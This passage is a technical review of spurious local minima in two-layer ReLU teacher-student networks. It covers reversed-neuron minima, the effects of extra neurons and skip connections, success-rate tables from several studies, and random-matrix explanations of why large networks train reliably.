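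Du and colleagues proved that gradient descent with small steps reaches the teacher's solution from any start that meets three conditions. The filter must start less than 90 degrees from the teacher's, $a\cdot a^*$ must be positive, and the sum of the student's output weights must be no larger in magnitude than the teacher's sum. Flipping the signs of a random filter and of random output weights gives four starts. One meets the first two conditions, and another can lead to the sub-optimal minimum. Both outcomes therefore have a substantial probability, and restarting from new random weights eventually succeeds.

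### Two neurons with output weights of opposite sign

Sandbrink and colleagues reduced the two-neuron problem to two numbers. For fixed student directions, the loss is a simple bowl in the output weights, so they assumed that the output weights always take their best values. The lengths of the input weights then drop out, because a longer ReLU neuron is the same as one with a larger output weight. With two Gaussian inputs and no biases, the loss depends only on the angles $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ of the two students:

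$$L(\theta_1,\theta_2)=\tfrac12\,a^{*\top}\big[K_{TT}-K_{TS}K_{SS}^{-1}K_{TS}^{\top}\big]a^*$$

Each $K$ is a 2 × 2 matrix of the average products $k(\theta)$ from the two-neuron model, between teachers, between students, or between teachers and students. The last term is the part of the teacher's output that the two student directions can reproduce.

When both teacher output weights were 1, every path from a 10 × 10 grid of starting angles reached the perfect solution at each of 16 teacher angles between 11 and 180 degrees. This is numerical evidence rather than a proof, but it agrees with the two-neuron theorem of Li and colleagues.

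With teacher output weights of −1 and 1, some paths ended at a sub-optimal minimum at every angle tested. Sandbrink and colleagues describe these minima as points where both students align with the same teacher neuron and leave the other unmatched. For perpendicular teachers, solving the formula gives a minimum with a loss of 0.18, about half the loss of a zero network. Both students are on the positive teacher neuron's side, about 35 and 75 degrees from it, with output weights of about 1.1 and −0.4. The second student has the correct negative sign but points about 165 degrees away from the negative teacher neuron, so it has its kink in nearly the right place and is active on the wrong side. The first student tilts away from the negative teacher neuron, which supplies part of the missing linear function. A mirror-image minimum exists on the other side. The students did not escape when they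 also learned biases slowly.

The effect of the angle between the teacher neurons is less clear. In the two-angle model, fewer starts lead to sub-optimal minima as this angle grows. For ordinary networks trained on 10,000 examples, the main text of the same paper reports that more students get stuck as the angle grows, but its appendix reports that the success rate roughly rises, so the trend in trained networks is unsettled.

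Same-sign teachers also lose their advantage in ordinary training. Many of their students got stuck, and the success rate was slightly lower than for opposite-sign teachers. Biases and finite data, which the two-angle model leaves out, cause most of these failures.

### Three neurons in a plane

Equal signs do not rule out sub-optimal minima once the teacher has three neurons. Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Spurious Minima for Planar Features by Skip Connections*, constructed a teacher with two inputs, three neurons of length 1 at angles of 0, 150 and 240 degrees, and output weights of 1. They proved that its loss has a sub-optimal minimum at these student weights, where strength means the length of the input weights times the output weight:

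| Student direction | Strength | Nearly opposite to the teacher neuron at |
|---|---|---|
| 190° | 1.39 | 0° |
| 320° | 1.00 | 150° |
| 65° | 0.60 | 240° |

All three student neurons point roughly opposite to their teacher neurons. If each pointed exactly opposite with strength 1, the only error would be the linear function $(v_1+v_2+v_3)\cdot x$. The three teacher vectors nearly cancel, so this error is small and the loss is 0.134. Turning the students by 5 to 10 degrees and changing their strengths lowers the loss to 0.0042. A network that outputs zero has a loss of 0.97, so a run that ends at this minimum looks almost perfect.

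The proof begins with approximate coordinates for the minimum. In a tiny box around that point, the loss curves upward in every direction, with curvature at least 0.0099, and the gradient at the centre is below $10^{-10}$. The loss is therefore higher at the edges of the box than at the centre, so the box contains a true minimum. The loss there cannot be zero, because the teacher's output has a kink along a line where none of the students has one. Generative AI did much of the proof search, and the proof checker Lean verified the result.

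This minimum exists at every student width of three or more. Splitting the third student neuron into any number of copies with positive shares again gives a local minimum, because the loss with the copies apart is never lower than the loss with them merged at their average angle. Extra neurons tend to become duplicates in this setting. Zimmermann and colleagues also proved that, with two inputs and positive output weights, a student at a critical point has at most twice as many distinct directions as the teacher has neurons. These results do not establish how often training reaches the minimum in a wide network.

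### What a linear skip connection changes

A linear skip connection is a direct path from the input to the output that adds a trainable linear function $b\cdot x$. ReLU splits into an even part and a linear part, $\sigma(z)=\frac12|z|+\frac12 z$. On Gaussian inputs the two parts are uncorrelated, so the loss without a skip connection is a sum of two terms:

$$L = L_{\text{even}}+\tfrac18\Big\|\sum_i s_i w_i-\sum_k t_k v_k\Big\|^2$$

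Here $s_i$ and $w_i$ are the strengths and unit directions of the students, and $t_k$ and $v_k$ are those of the teachers. $L_{\text{even}}$ is the loss of the same networks with $\frac12|z|$ in place of ReLU. It depends on where the kinks are but not on which side of them the neurons are active.

At the three-neuron minimum, $L_{\text{even}}$ is 0.0041 and the linear term is 0.0001. Moving the students' kinks onto the teacher's would reduce $L_{\text{even}}$ to zero but raise the linear term to 0.134. With a skip connection, $b$ can cancel the linear error, so the students can reach exactly the reversed directions and the network fits the teacher perfectly.

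Zimmermann and colleagues proved that if the student has a skip connection and at least as many neurons as the teacher, every local minimum with non-negative student output weights has zero loss. The result holds in any input dimension and for any number of teacher neurons, provided the teacher neurons have positive output weights and their directions lie in one plane. They show that at a sub-optimal minimum the kink lines of student and teacher neurons would have to alternate around the circle, which is impossible if the student has more neurons than the teacher. If the numbers are equal, they construct a downhill direction.

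The theorem does not cover teachers with negative output weights, or minima at which some student output weights are negative. Zimmermann and colleagues conjecture that the restriction to a plane is unnecessary. Their result concerns only the loss landscape, and they do not prove that gradient descent converges.

### Six or more perpendicular neurons

Sub-optimal minima seem to appear only with six or more neurons when the teacher neurons are perpendicular and all output weights are 1. Safran and Shamir proved that they exist when student and teacher both have between 6 and 20 neurons. With five or fewer, their gradient descent runs always seemed to reach a global minimum.

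To prove that a true minimum lay near a run's stopping point, they bounded the loss around that point. Let $\varepsilon$ bound the length of the gradient there, let $\lambda$ be the smallest Hessian eigenvalue, and let $B$ bound the third derivatives nearby. Moving a distance $t$ in any direction then changes the loss by at least

$$-\varepsilon t+\tfrac12\lambda t^2-\tfrac16Bt^3$$

If $\varepsilon$ is tiny, the loss is higher everywhere on a sphere of some small radius $r$ than at its centre, so there is a local minimum inside. A bound on how fast the loss can change shows that the loss at this minimum is not zero. For six neurons, $\lambda$ was at least 0.0047, the radius was $1.1\times10^{-7}$, and the loss was at least 0.025. Adding inputs that the teacher ignores leaves the minimum in place, and random Gaussian teacher vectors are nearly perpendicular in high dimensions, so almost all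 such teachers have sub-optimal minima too.

Gradient descent reaches these minima more and more often as the networks grow. Each row summarises 1,000 runs:

| Neurons in teacher and student | Runs that ended at a sub-optimal minimum | Average loss there |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | 0.025 |
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.021 |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.022 |
| 12 | 58.5% | 0.021 |
| 15 | 80.3% | 0.024 |
| 20 | 94.0% | 0.033 |

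All three failed runs with six neurons ended at the same point, up to the order of the neurons. One student neuron has a weight of −0.60 along its own teacher direction and 0.22 along each of the others, so it points 140 degrees away from the teacher neuron it fails to match. The other five are almost correct, with weights of 0.99 along their own directions, but each also has 0.31 along the unmatched teacher neuron.

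Arjevani and Field (2021), in *Analytic Study of Families of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, derived formulas for sub-optimal minima with one reversed neuron, in networks with $d$ neurons and $d$ inputs. For large $d$, the reversed neuron points almost exactly opposite to its target direction, and each of the others tilts by about $2/d$ towards that target. Each of the others is active on half of the inputs, so together the $d-1$ tilts add up to about $x_1$, the linear function missing from the reversed neuron's output. The sum fluctuates from input to input, which leaves a loss of about $1/(2d)$. Smaller adjustments to the weights reduce the loss to $(\frac12-\frac{2}{\pi^2})/d$, or about $0.30/d$.

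Other minima have two or three reversed neurons, with losses of about $0.59/d$ and $0.89/d$ respectively. With 20 neurons, there are 20 sub-optimal minima with one reversed neuron for every global minimum, 190 with two and 1,140 with three. This probably explains why the average loss in the experiments rises at larger widths although the loss per reversed neuron falls. In other families nearly all neurons are reversed, and the loss approaches $\frac12-\frac1\pi$, or about 0.18. Standard random starts seem to lead more often to the low-loss families, but Arjevani and Field could not explain why.

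They also treated $d$ as a continuous number and found a bifurcation at $d\approx5.71$, where the critical point with one reversed neuron changes from a saddle to a minimum. This fits the experiments, where failures begin at six neurons.

The formulas exist because the minima are highly symmetric. The perfect solution stays the same if we reorder the neurons and the inputs in the same way. In *On the Principle of Least Symmetry Breaking in Shallow ReLU Models*, Arjevani and Field (2019) observed that the sub-optimal minima keep most of this symmetry. With one reversed neuron, for instance, we can still reorder all the others, so a few numbers describe the whole weight matrix, however large it is. They saw the same pattern with inputs spread uniformly between −1 and 1, with some other activations, and with a few more layers, but not with inputs between 0 and 2.

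With output weights fixed at 1, the Hessian eigenvalues at global and sub-optimal minima differ only by terms of order $1/\sqrt d$, so we cannot tell from curvature which minima are sub-optimal.

### Why these results do not conflict

The theorems and experiments cover different networks:

| Source | Teacher neurons | Student neurons | Teacher output weights | Teacher directions | Student output weights | Sub-optimal minima |
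|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 2 | 2 | both 1 | up to 90° apart | fixed at 1 | none with both weight vectors non-zero |
| Sandbrink and colleagues | 2 | 2 | both 1 | 11° to 180° apart | always at their best values | none found |
| Sandbrink and colleagues | 2 | 2 | −1 and 1 | 11° to 180° apart | always at their best values | found at every angle |
| Zimmermann and colleagues | 3 | 3 or more | all 1 | 0°, 150° and 240° | positive, trained or fixed | proved |
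| Zimmermann and colleagues, with skip connection | any number | at least as many | all positive | in one plane | trained | none with non-negative output weights |
| Safran and Shamir | 6 to 20 | the same | all 1 | perpendicular | fixed at 1 | proved |
| Arjevani and Field | 9 or more | the same | all 1 | perpendicular | trained | proved |

Training the output weights is therefore no general cure, since sub-optimal minima exist with and without it.

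### How often trained networks fail

In ordinary training, with biases in the students, Sandbrink and colleagues compared three types of teacher:

- In *maximally dissimilar* teachers, the neurons point in directions as different as possible, and half of the output weights are 1 and half −1.
- *Standard* teachers have random Gaussian weight vectors, random output weights and no biases.
- In *minimally dissimilar* teachers, all neurons point within 22.5 degrees of a common direction and have output weight 1. They differ mainly in their biases, which shift the kinks.

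They drew ten teachers for each setting and trained 50 students per teacher, each with as many neurons as the teacher. (This makes 500 runs per type and setting, but their results list 1,500.) These are the shares of completed ReLU runs that reached the global minimum:

| Neurons | Inputs | Maximally dissimilar | Standard | Minimally dissimilar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 72% | 67% | 52% |
| 4 | 2 | 65% | 48% | 31% |
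| 8 | 2 | 50% | 27% | 8% |
| 16 | 2 | 3% | 10% | 1% |
| 4 | 4 | 81% | 74% | 54% |
| 4 | 8 | 82% | 79% | 63% |
| 4 | 16 | 73% | 63% | 48% |

The task gets harder with more neurons and easier with more inputs, up to eight inputs. The results for 16 neurons are weak evidence because only about 300 of 1,500 runs finished within the time limit. For 16 inputs, 1,000 finished. Tanh and softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, gave the same ranking of teachers in most settings.

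The students did better when the teacher neurons pulled them in different directions from the start than when the teacher neurons were similar. This may be surprising, since similar teacher neurons share a strong common direction that students could learn first and then refine.

### Three kinds of ending

A run can end at a global minimum, at an interior minimum, or with a neuron out of bounds. At an interior minimum, as at the minima in the sections above, all kinks are still among the training inputs. A neuron is out of bounds when its kink has moved past all the training inputs. It is then either dead (inactive on every input) or linear (active on every input). A linear neuron still gets a gradient, but the gradient does not bring the kink back if the neuron's output weight has the wrong sign for the remaining error.

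A kink can move out of bounds even with one student neuron and one teacher neuron. With unlimited Gaussian data and output weights always at their optimal values, every path reaches the global minimum. However, if the student starts at a large angle to the teacher, its kink first moves far from the origin. With 10,000 examples, there is no data that far out, so the kink never returns. In ordinary training, students whose output weight started with the wrong sign failed at every starting angle.

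Students of maximally dissimilar teachers had fewer neurons out of bounds than students of other teachers but ended at interior minima more often. To separate the effects of sign and direction, Sandbrink and colleagues trained students on two mixed types of teacher, one with dissimilar directions and equal signs and one with similar directions and mixed signs. Both types were almost as hard to learn as the minimally dissimilar teachers, so high success needs variety in both sign and direction. With equal signs, most failures came from neurons going out of bounds, while with mixed signs most came from interior minima, as in the two-angle model.

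### Predicting the ending from the start

The initial overlap between a student and its teacher is the largest sum of $a_i a_j^*\,w_i\cdot w_j^*$ over matched pairs of neurons that any pairing gives. It is high when each teacher neuron has its own student neuron with a similar direction and the same sign. For two teacher neurons in a plane, ignoring signs, the average overlap of a random start is proportional to $\sin(\theta^*/2)$, where $\theta^*$ is the angle between them, so it is 3.6 times as large at 90 degrees as at 22.5 degrees.

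For each teacher, Sandbrink and colleagues tested how well the overlap separates runs with one kind of ending from all the others. It did better than chance for global minima and for runs with neurons out of bounds, but not for interior minima. The starting directions and signs therefore help to predict whether a neuron will leave the range of the data, but not whether the students will settle in the wrong arrangement within it.

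### Faster output weights and slower biases

If neurons move outside the range of the data because their output weights have the wrong sign, then correcting the sign sooner should help. Sandbrink and colleagues raised the learning rate of the output weights and the output bias and lowered that of the biases inside the neurons, in some cases by a factor of ten or more. Success rates rose for all three types of teacher, mainly because fewer neurons went out of bounds. The reverse change, which sped up the inner biases, drove more neurons out of bounds and lowered the success rates.

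Switching from gradient flow to the Adam optimiser did not raise success rates. Adam adapts each parameter's step to the size of its recent gradients, which does not ensure that an output weight changes sign before the kink has left the data.

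## How extra neurons change the chance of success

On the two-point data set, where the target is 1 at $x=1$ and ½ at $x=-1$, a single ReLU neuron fits only the first point with probability 3/8, fits only the second with probability 3/8, and otherwise dies. A wider network adds up the outputs of $m$ such neurons, with small Gaussian starting weights. Each neuron responds to only one of the two inputs, so neurons that respond to different inputs never affect each other. To fit a point, the network needs only one neuron that would fit that point on its own, because the neuron's output keeps growing until the error there is zero.

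The network fails if it has no neuron for the first point, which has probability $(5/8)^m$, or none for the second, which is equally likely. Both happen at once if every neuron dies, with probability $(1/4)^m$. Adding the first two probabilities counts this case twice, so the probability of fitting both points is

$$P(m)=1-2\left(\tfrac58\right)^m+\left(\tfrac14\right)^m$$

Missing the first point costs a loss of ½ and missing the second costs 1/8, which makes the average final loss $(5/8)^{m+1}$.

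| Neurons | Probability of fitting both points | Average final loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.095 |
| 8 | 0.95 | 0.015 |
| 12 | 0.99 | 0.002 |

Two well-placed neurons would fit the data, but a randomly initialised network needs about twelve to be fairly likely to fit it, because each extra neuron gives it another chance of starting in the right basin.

Extra neurons improve the chance of success only if they can turn in different directions. On the three-point data set of Boursier and Flammarion, when the starting weights are small, every active neuron turns in the same direction, and a network of any width gets stuck at a straight-line fit.

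### Extra neurons also remove minima

In Safran and Shamir's experiments with 12 perpendicular teacher neurons, 58.5% of runs with 12 student neurons got stuck, but only 0.3% of runs with 13 did. One more random draw can hardly explain a drop that large, so the extra neuron also changes the loss landscape.

Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, studied what happens to a sub-optimal minimum when one of its neurons splits into two copies. The copies can lower the loss by moving apart if the neuron's inner Hessian has a negative eigenvalue. For ReLU neurons, moving the copies slightly apart in opposite directions raises their total output only near the kink, which helps if the network's output was too low there. With $d$ inputs there are $d-1$ directions in which to separate the copies, and one that lowers the loss is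 enough.

Their theorem covers perpendicular teacher neurons of length 1 and students with at most as many neurons as the teacher. If the lengths of the student vectors at a sub-optimal minimum add up to no more than the number of teacher neurons, splitting at least one student neuron into two copies creates a direction in which the loss decreases. The minimum then becomes a saddle in the network with one more neuron, no matter how the copies share the original neuron's weight. The point also stops being a minimum if the added neuron has zero weights instead.

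Safran and colleagues could not prove that every minimum satisfies the condition on the lengths, so they checked it by experiment. For every size from 6 to 100 neurons, they ran gradient descent 500 times from ordinary starts and 100 times from very long weight vectors. Every minimum they found satisfied the condition, and every neuron they examined at these minima had a downhill split. For example, at the six-neuron minimum with one reversed neuron, the lengths add up to 5.98. The eigenvalues of the reversed neuron's inner Hessian add up to −0.29, so at least one is negative.

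The argument is weakest in two dimensions, where the copies can be separated in only one direction. The three-neuron minimum of Zimmermann and colleagues is in two dimensions, and it persists at every width.

### Where the new downhill path leads

The larger network can have minima of its own, so a downhill direction at the old minimum does not guarantee a path to zero loss. The smallest example that Safran and Shamir found has 8 teacher neurons and 9 students. Seven students nearly match a teacher neuron each. The other two point 120 and 160 degrees away from the eighth teacher neuron, and 40 degrees away from each other. They look like the two halves of a reversed neuron that split and then settled again. The loss is 0.021, the same as the average for stuck runs with 8 students.

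Arjevani and Field (2022), in *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, worked out how many extra neurons it takes to remove several families of minima. Minima with one reversed neuron first appear at 6 teacher neurons, and one extra neuron only raises that number to 8, which fits the example above. Two extra neurons turn all of these minima into saddles and create no new ones of this kind.

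The most symmetric family of minima, in which every neuron is reversed, becomes a family of saddles when a single neuron is added. In the limit of many inputs, the smallest Hessian eigenvalue changes from 0.091 to about −0.0075, which is only slightly negative. By the escape-time formula, the offset of a run near this saddle takes about 300 units of time to grow tenfold, so the run might easily look stuck.

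### Reducing the network to its overlaps

Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, extended this question from the minima to the training runs that end in them. They used the same student, teacher and loss as Safran and Shamir's experiments, and trained the student with gradient flow.

Like Saad and Solla, they track only the overlaps $Q_{ij}$ between student vectors $i$ and $j$, and $R_{im}$ between student vector $i$ and teacher vector $m$. With 17 neurons in each network, there are 442 different overlaps, whatever the number of inputs. The student would have 13,328 weights with 784 inputs.

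The overlaps all stop changing when gradient descent reaches a minimum. Huang and colleagues noticed that the student neurons at the end of a stuck run form two groups. In one group, $k_1$ students point against their teacher neuron, and in the other, the remaining students point roughly along theirs. They assumed that all students in a group are equivalent. When the student and teacher networks have equal widths, this leaves 11 equations in 11 unknowns, which a computer can solve for each value of $k_1$.

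The solutions predict a separate loss level for each number of reversed neurons. When Huang and colleagues ran the dynamics from 10,000 random starts, the final losses clustered at these levels, with few in between. The levels were less sharp in simulations with 196 to 784 inputs and randomly drawn teachers, especially with fewer inputs, but they did not shift.

### Why a reversed neuron stays reversed

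The aligned students compensate for the reversed ones, and this compensation then holds the reversed ones in place. The linear term of the loss depends on the difference between the sum of the student vectors and the sum of the teacher vectors. At the six-neuron minimum, for example, these sums are 0.94 and 1 along the unmatched teacher direction, and the linear term is only 0.0005.

Reversing the bad neuron's whole weight vector while the others stay fixed leaves its kink in place, so the even part of the loss does not change. But the total along the unmatched direction jumps to 2.14, the totals along the other directions fall to 0.56, and the loss rises from 0.025 to 0.31. The neuron could reverse without this rise only if the other five moved at the same time, and no small step in that direction lowers the loss. Huang and colleagues add that the more neurons are reversed, the more compensation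 they need, until the arrangement becomes unstable.

Experiments with other activations and with constrained weights support this explanation. Reversed neurons also appeared with leaky ReLU, which has a slope of 0.01 for negative inputs. They did not appear in a few 12-neuron runs with the error function. That function is odd, so a reversed neuron's output has the wrong sign everywhere, and no linear function can correct it. When Huang and colleagues forced the student vectors to stay perpendicular, the aligned students could not tilt to compensate, and the separate loss levels disappeared. This did not improve training, however, and runs with 17 student and 17 teacher neurons ended at losses between 0.18 and 0.30.

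### Seventeen teacher neurons

Their main count covers a teacher with 17 neurons. The columns give the share of 10,000 random starts that ended with each number of reversed students:

| Reversed students | 17 students | 18 students | 19 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (global minimum) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| 1 | 27.52% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
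| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0% |

One extra neuron removes the family of minima with one reversed student, but families with two or more remain. Huang and colleagues found that the extra neuron has nonzero weight in these minima, so they are not the old minima with an idle neuron attached. The 18-student column adds up to only 81%. Most of the other runs probably either ended with five or more reversed students, which also occur at this width, or did not settle.

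According to Arjevani and Field's result, some of these minima should still exist with 17 teacher neurons and one extra student neuron, so the zero for one reversed student neuron does not quite prove that they are gone. If they do exist, hardly any initialisations lead to them. With 8 teacher neurons, only one run in 1,000 ended at one.

The paper states that nearly all runs with one extra neuron reach zero loss, but its own count is 59%. A second table, which compares training methods on the same task, gives 13.25%, 64.18% and 77.50% for plain gradient descent with 17, 18 and 19 students. The first two figures are close to those in the main count, but the third is 22 percentage points lower. Huang and colleagues don't explain the gap in the main text or appendices, and their detailed run statistics for plain gradient descent stop at one extra neuron.

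The higher figure looks more reliable. When the output weights were also trained, 99.48% of runs with 19 student neurons succeeded, and Safran and Shamir saw no failures in 1,000 runs at the same widths. A stricter cut-off on training time or final loss could have produced the lower figure, but that is a guess.

The appendix gives a success rate of 57.50% with 18 students, so the paper has three figures for that case too. With 10,000 runs, chance alone shifts each figure by about half a percentage point, so the differences must come from how Huang and colleagues ran or counted the runs. The appendix also reports that 5.62% of these runs ended in neither kind of minimum.

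Both groups also counted stuck runs at other sizes:

| Teacher neurons | Equal width, Safran and Shamir | Equal width, Huang and colleagues | One extra student, Safran and Shamir | One extra student, Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.6% | 13.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 12 | 58.5% | 54.6% | 0.3% | 5.7% |
| 15 | 80.3% | 78.0% | 10.1% | 18.1% |
| 17 | 89.7% | 86.8% | 20.9% | 36.9% |
| 19 | 93.4% | 92.5% | 49.1% | 51.5% |

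The two studies' counts agree well when the student and teacher have equal width, but much less well when the student has one extra neuron. In both studies, the benefit of a single extra neuron shrinks quickly as the teacher grows. Two extra neurons were enough for nearly every run to succeed at the sizes tested, but neither study went beyond about 20 neurons, so the number of extra neurons needed for a teacher with 100 neurons is unknown.

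### Perfect solutions join up

An extra neuron also connects the perfect solutions. With equal widths, the $17!$ orderings of the students are isolated points with higher loss between them. With one spare student, two students can swap teachers without any error on the way:

1. The spare student grows along the first teacher vector while student 1 shrinks to zero.
2. Student 1 grows along the second teacher vector while student 2 shrinks to zero.
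3. Student 2 grows along the first teacher vector while the spare student shrinks back to zero.

The shares along each teacher vector add up to 1 throughout, so the loss stays at zero. Huang and colleagues found such flat paths numerically, and also flat paths between different versions of the surviving sub-optimal minima. A run can therefore drift along a connected set of equally bad solutions without improving. Between minima with two reversed students, some of the paths they computed had a barrier, and others dipped to zero loss on the way.

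### Slower convergence

Extra neurons make the last part of training much slower. Xu and Du (2023), in *Over-Parameterization Exponentially Slows Down Gradient Descent for Learning a Single Neuron*, studied a teacher with one ReLU neuron, Gaussian inputs and small random starting weights. The loss falls exponentially with one student neuron, but only like $1/t^3$ after $t$ steps with two or more. They proved matching upper and lower bounds for the $1/t^3$ rate.

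Two students show why. Let the teacher vector be $(1,0)$ and the students $(\frac12,z)$ and $(\frac12,-z)$. The students add up to the teacher, so the output is wrong only on inputs between their two kinks. Both the width of that wedge and the error inside it are proportional to $z$, which makes the loss proportional to $z^3$. For small $z$, gradient flow gives

$$L\approx\frac{4z^3}{3\pi},\qquad \frac{dz}{dt}\approx-\frac{2z^2}{\pi},\qquad\text{so}\qquad z\approx\frac{\pi}{2t},\quad L\approx\frac{\pi^2}{6t^3}$$

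Reducing the loss from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-9}$ takes a single student about 7 more units of time. It takes the pair about 1,060 more, raising its total from 118 to 1,180.

The slow direction is the one in which two copies of a neuron move apart. At a sub-optimal minimum, errors near the kink can make the loss curve downward in this direction, which lets the run escape. At a perfect solution there are no errors, so the curvature in this direction is zero and gradient descent doesn't pull the copies together quickly.

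Safran and colleagues proved a related result for several perpendicular teacher neurons. When the student and teacher have equal widths, the loss around a perfect solution curves upward in every direction, with curvature at least 0.09. With any extra student neuron, points with some downward curvature lie arbitrarily close to every perfect solution where the loss is smooth. Gradient descent still returns to the solution from most directions, except those in which the movements of the copies cancel, as in the two-student example.

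This slowness matters little for most purposes, since the pair's loss is already $1.6\times10^{-6}$ at time 100, but it affects the count of successes. The pair would need more than a million units of time to reach the threshold of $10^{-18}$ that Sandbrink and colleagues used, so a shorter run would count as a failure even though the pair isn't trapped.

Extra neurons can also raise the final loss if they cannot shrink. In one set of runs, Huang and colleagues kept every student vector at its initial length of 1. With 17 students for 17 teacher neurons, this worked about as well as ordinary gradient descent (14.12% of runs succeeded). With 19 students, the two extra neurons could not shrink to zero, and even the best runs ended at a loss of about 0.355.

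## From small models to large networks

With 17 teacher and 17 student neurons, nearly nine runs in ten ended at a sub-optimal minimum. Large image classifiers are far more consistent. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a standard network with 274,000 weights, on CIFAR-10 from three random starts. Its accuracy on new photographs averaged 91.7%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. One explanation for this consistency relies only on the number of weights.

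### Why random functions have few bad minima

A critical point is a minimum only if no direction leads downhill. As a crude model, suppose the sign of each Hessian eigenvalue is a fair coin toss. With ten parameters, one critical point in 1,024 is then a minimum, and with a hundred parameters, about one in $10^{30}$. The eigenvalues of a random symmetric matrix also repel each other, which lowers the odds further. For a 2 × 2 matrix from the Gaussian orthogonal ensemble, the chance that both eigenvalues are positive is about 15%, compared with 25% under the coin-toss model.

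Dauphin and colleagues applied this reasoning to neural networks in 2014, using results that physicists had derived for random functions. They concluded that saddles, not bad minima, are the main obstacle to training. In 2015, Choromanska and colleagues related the loss of a ReLU network to a spin glass, a physical model with random interactions. They came to a similar conclusion, that the minima lie in a narrow band close to the lowest loss.

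The loss comes in because it shifts all the eigenvalues together. Sarao Mannelli, Biroli and colleagues (2019), in *Who is Afraid of Big Bad Minima?*, work this out for a random loss on a sphere. Apart from a positive factor and a term that matters later, the Hessian at a critical point is $W+tI$. Here $W$ is a large random symmetric matrix whose eigenvalues fill the range from −2 to 2 with a semicircular density, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $t$ grows as the loss falls. The eigenvalues of the sum therefore run from $t-2$ to $t+2$:

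| $t$ | Share of directions that lead downhill |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 20% |
| 1.9 | 0.7% |
| 2 or more | none |

With 10,000 parameters, a critical point at $t=1.9$ still has about 67 downhill directions. Minima appear only below the loss at which $t$ reaches 2.

But the loss of a neural network is not a random function. To model it as a spin glass, Choromanska and colleagues had to assume that whether a ReLU neuron is active does not depend on the input, which is false of any real network. Symmetries also give the Hessian a structure that a matrix of independent random entries lacks. Arjevani and Field's reversed-neuron minima persist as the number of weights grows. In Safran and Shamir's runs with 20 neurons and 400 weights, 94% of initialisations led to a sub-optimal minimum.

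Those minima have a low loss, about 0.03 compared with 35 for a network that outputs zero, so they fit the claim that minima lie near the bottom. But a low loss is not enough if the task requires a loss of zero. Counting critical points also doesn't show which of them a training run will reach.

### Bad minima that random starts miss

Sarao Mannelli and colleagues studied a problem where gradient flow succeeds even though the landscape has exponentially many bad minima. In their spiked matrix-tensor model, the task is to recover a hidden signal of $N$ numbers from two noisy records, one of the products of all pairs of entries and one of the products of all triples (or larger groups). The pairs alone give a simple landscape, and the triples make it rugged. Gradient flow starts at a random point on a sphere, almost at right angles to the signal.

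The signal adds one term to the Hessian, which lowers the curvature by $\theta$ in the direction of the signal. If $\theta$ is at most 1, this change is lost among the random eigenvalues. Above 1, a single eigenvalue separates from the rest and moves to

$$t-\theta-\frac1\theta$$

and its eigenvector partly points towards the signal. Random-matrix theorists call this the BBP transition, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché.

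A run from a random start first approaches the threshold minima, those with $t=2$. They are the most numerous and the flattest, which gives them the largest basins. Since $\theta+1/\theta$ exceeds 2 for every $\theta$ above 1, these minima become saddles as soon as the transition happens. Deeper bad minima have a larger $t$ and stay stable for longer, but the run does not reach them, because the probability that a random start lies in one of their basins vanishes as $N$ grows.

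With triples and a noise variance of 1 for them, $\theta=s/\sqrt{s+2}$, where $s$ is the inverse noise variance of the pairs. The transition is then at $s=2$:

| $s$ | $\theta$ | Bad minima | Gradient flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 0.96 | yes | stays at the threshold minima |
| 2.3 | 1.11 | yes | finds the signal |
| 2.7 | 1.25 | none | finds the signal |

At $s=2.3$ the downward curvature at the former threshold minima is only about −0.02, while the largest upward curvature is about 8. Gradient descent therefore goes through a long plateau before escaping, as it does near any weak saddle.

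Sarao Mannelli and colleagues derived the transition using methods from theoretical physics. They call it a conjecture, though it matches the earlier numerical estimates. They stress that the transition depends on high dimension. In a low-dimensional problem, a random start has a fixed chance of landing in a bad basin, as in the one-neuron model.

### Downhill directions at the start

The curvature at the starting point can also contain information about the signal, which gradient descent may or may not have time to use. *From Zero to Hero* (Bonnaire, Biroli and Cammarota, 2024) tracks the Hessian during gradient descent on phase retrieval, the task of finding $N$ unknown numbers from $M$ measurements that have lost their signs. The outcome depends on the ratio $\alpha=M/N$.

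In the limit of infinite $N$, and for the loss studied, the Hessian at a random start contains no information about the signal when $\alpha$ is below 1.13. Above 6.55, gradient descent succeeds because the threshold minima are now saddles that lead to the signal. Between the two values, the loss initially curves downward towards the signal, but the direction of downward curvature rotates away from the signal during the descent, and the run ends at a bad minimum.

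Real problems have a finite $N$, which helps gradient descent find the signal. A random start overlaps with the signal by about $1/\sqrt N$, and the overlap grows exponentially while the favourable direction lasts. It has to grow about 45-fold (3.8 factors of $e$) for $N=2{,}048$ and 1,000-fold (6.9 factors of $e$) for $N=1{,}000{,}000$. A run can therefore escape before the direction disappears, even when $N$ is large. In one run with $N=2{,}048$ and $\alpha=3.1$, less than half the infinite-size threshold, the loss fell quickly to a plateau, stayed there for most of the run, and then dropped to zero. Another run, with $N=256$ and $\alpha=2$, ended at a bad minimum.

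*Overparametrization bends the landscape* (Annesi, Bocchi and Cammarota, 2025) extends the problem to students and teachers with several neurons that square their inputs. Widening the student usually lowers the number of measurements at which the initial Hessian points towards the teacher, though in a few settings it raises this threshold slightly. In the limit of a very wide student and a teacher with one neuron, the threshold falls to $\alpha=0.5$, below which no method does better than guessing. The analysis covers only the starting point, so it suggests an easier start but does not show how often training succeeds.

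### Straight lines between trained networks

Researchers cannot list all the minima of a network with millions of weights, so they compare finished training runs. Two runs can differ in their parameters, in the function they compute, or in the loss they reach. Runs that reach different losses must compute different functions, and therefore have different parameters. However, runs with different parameters can compute the same function, and runs that compute different functions can reach the same loss.

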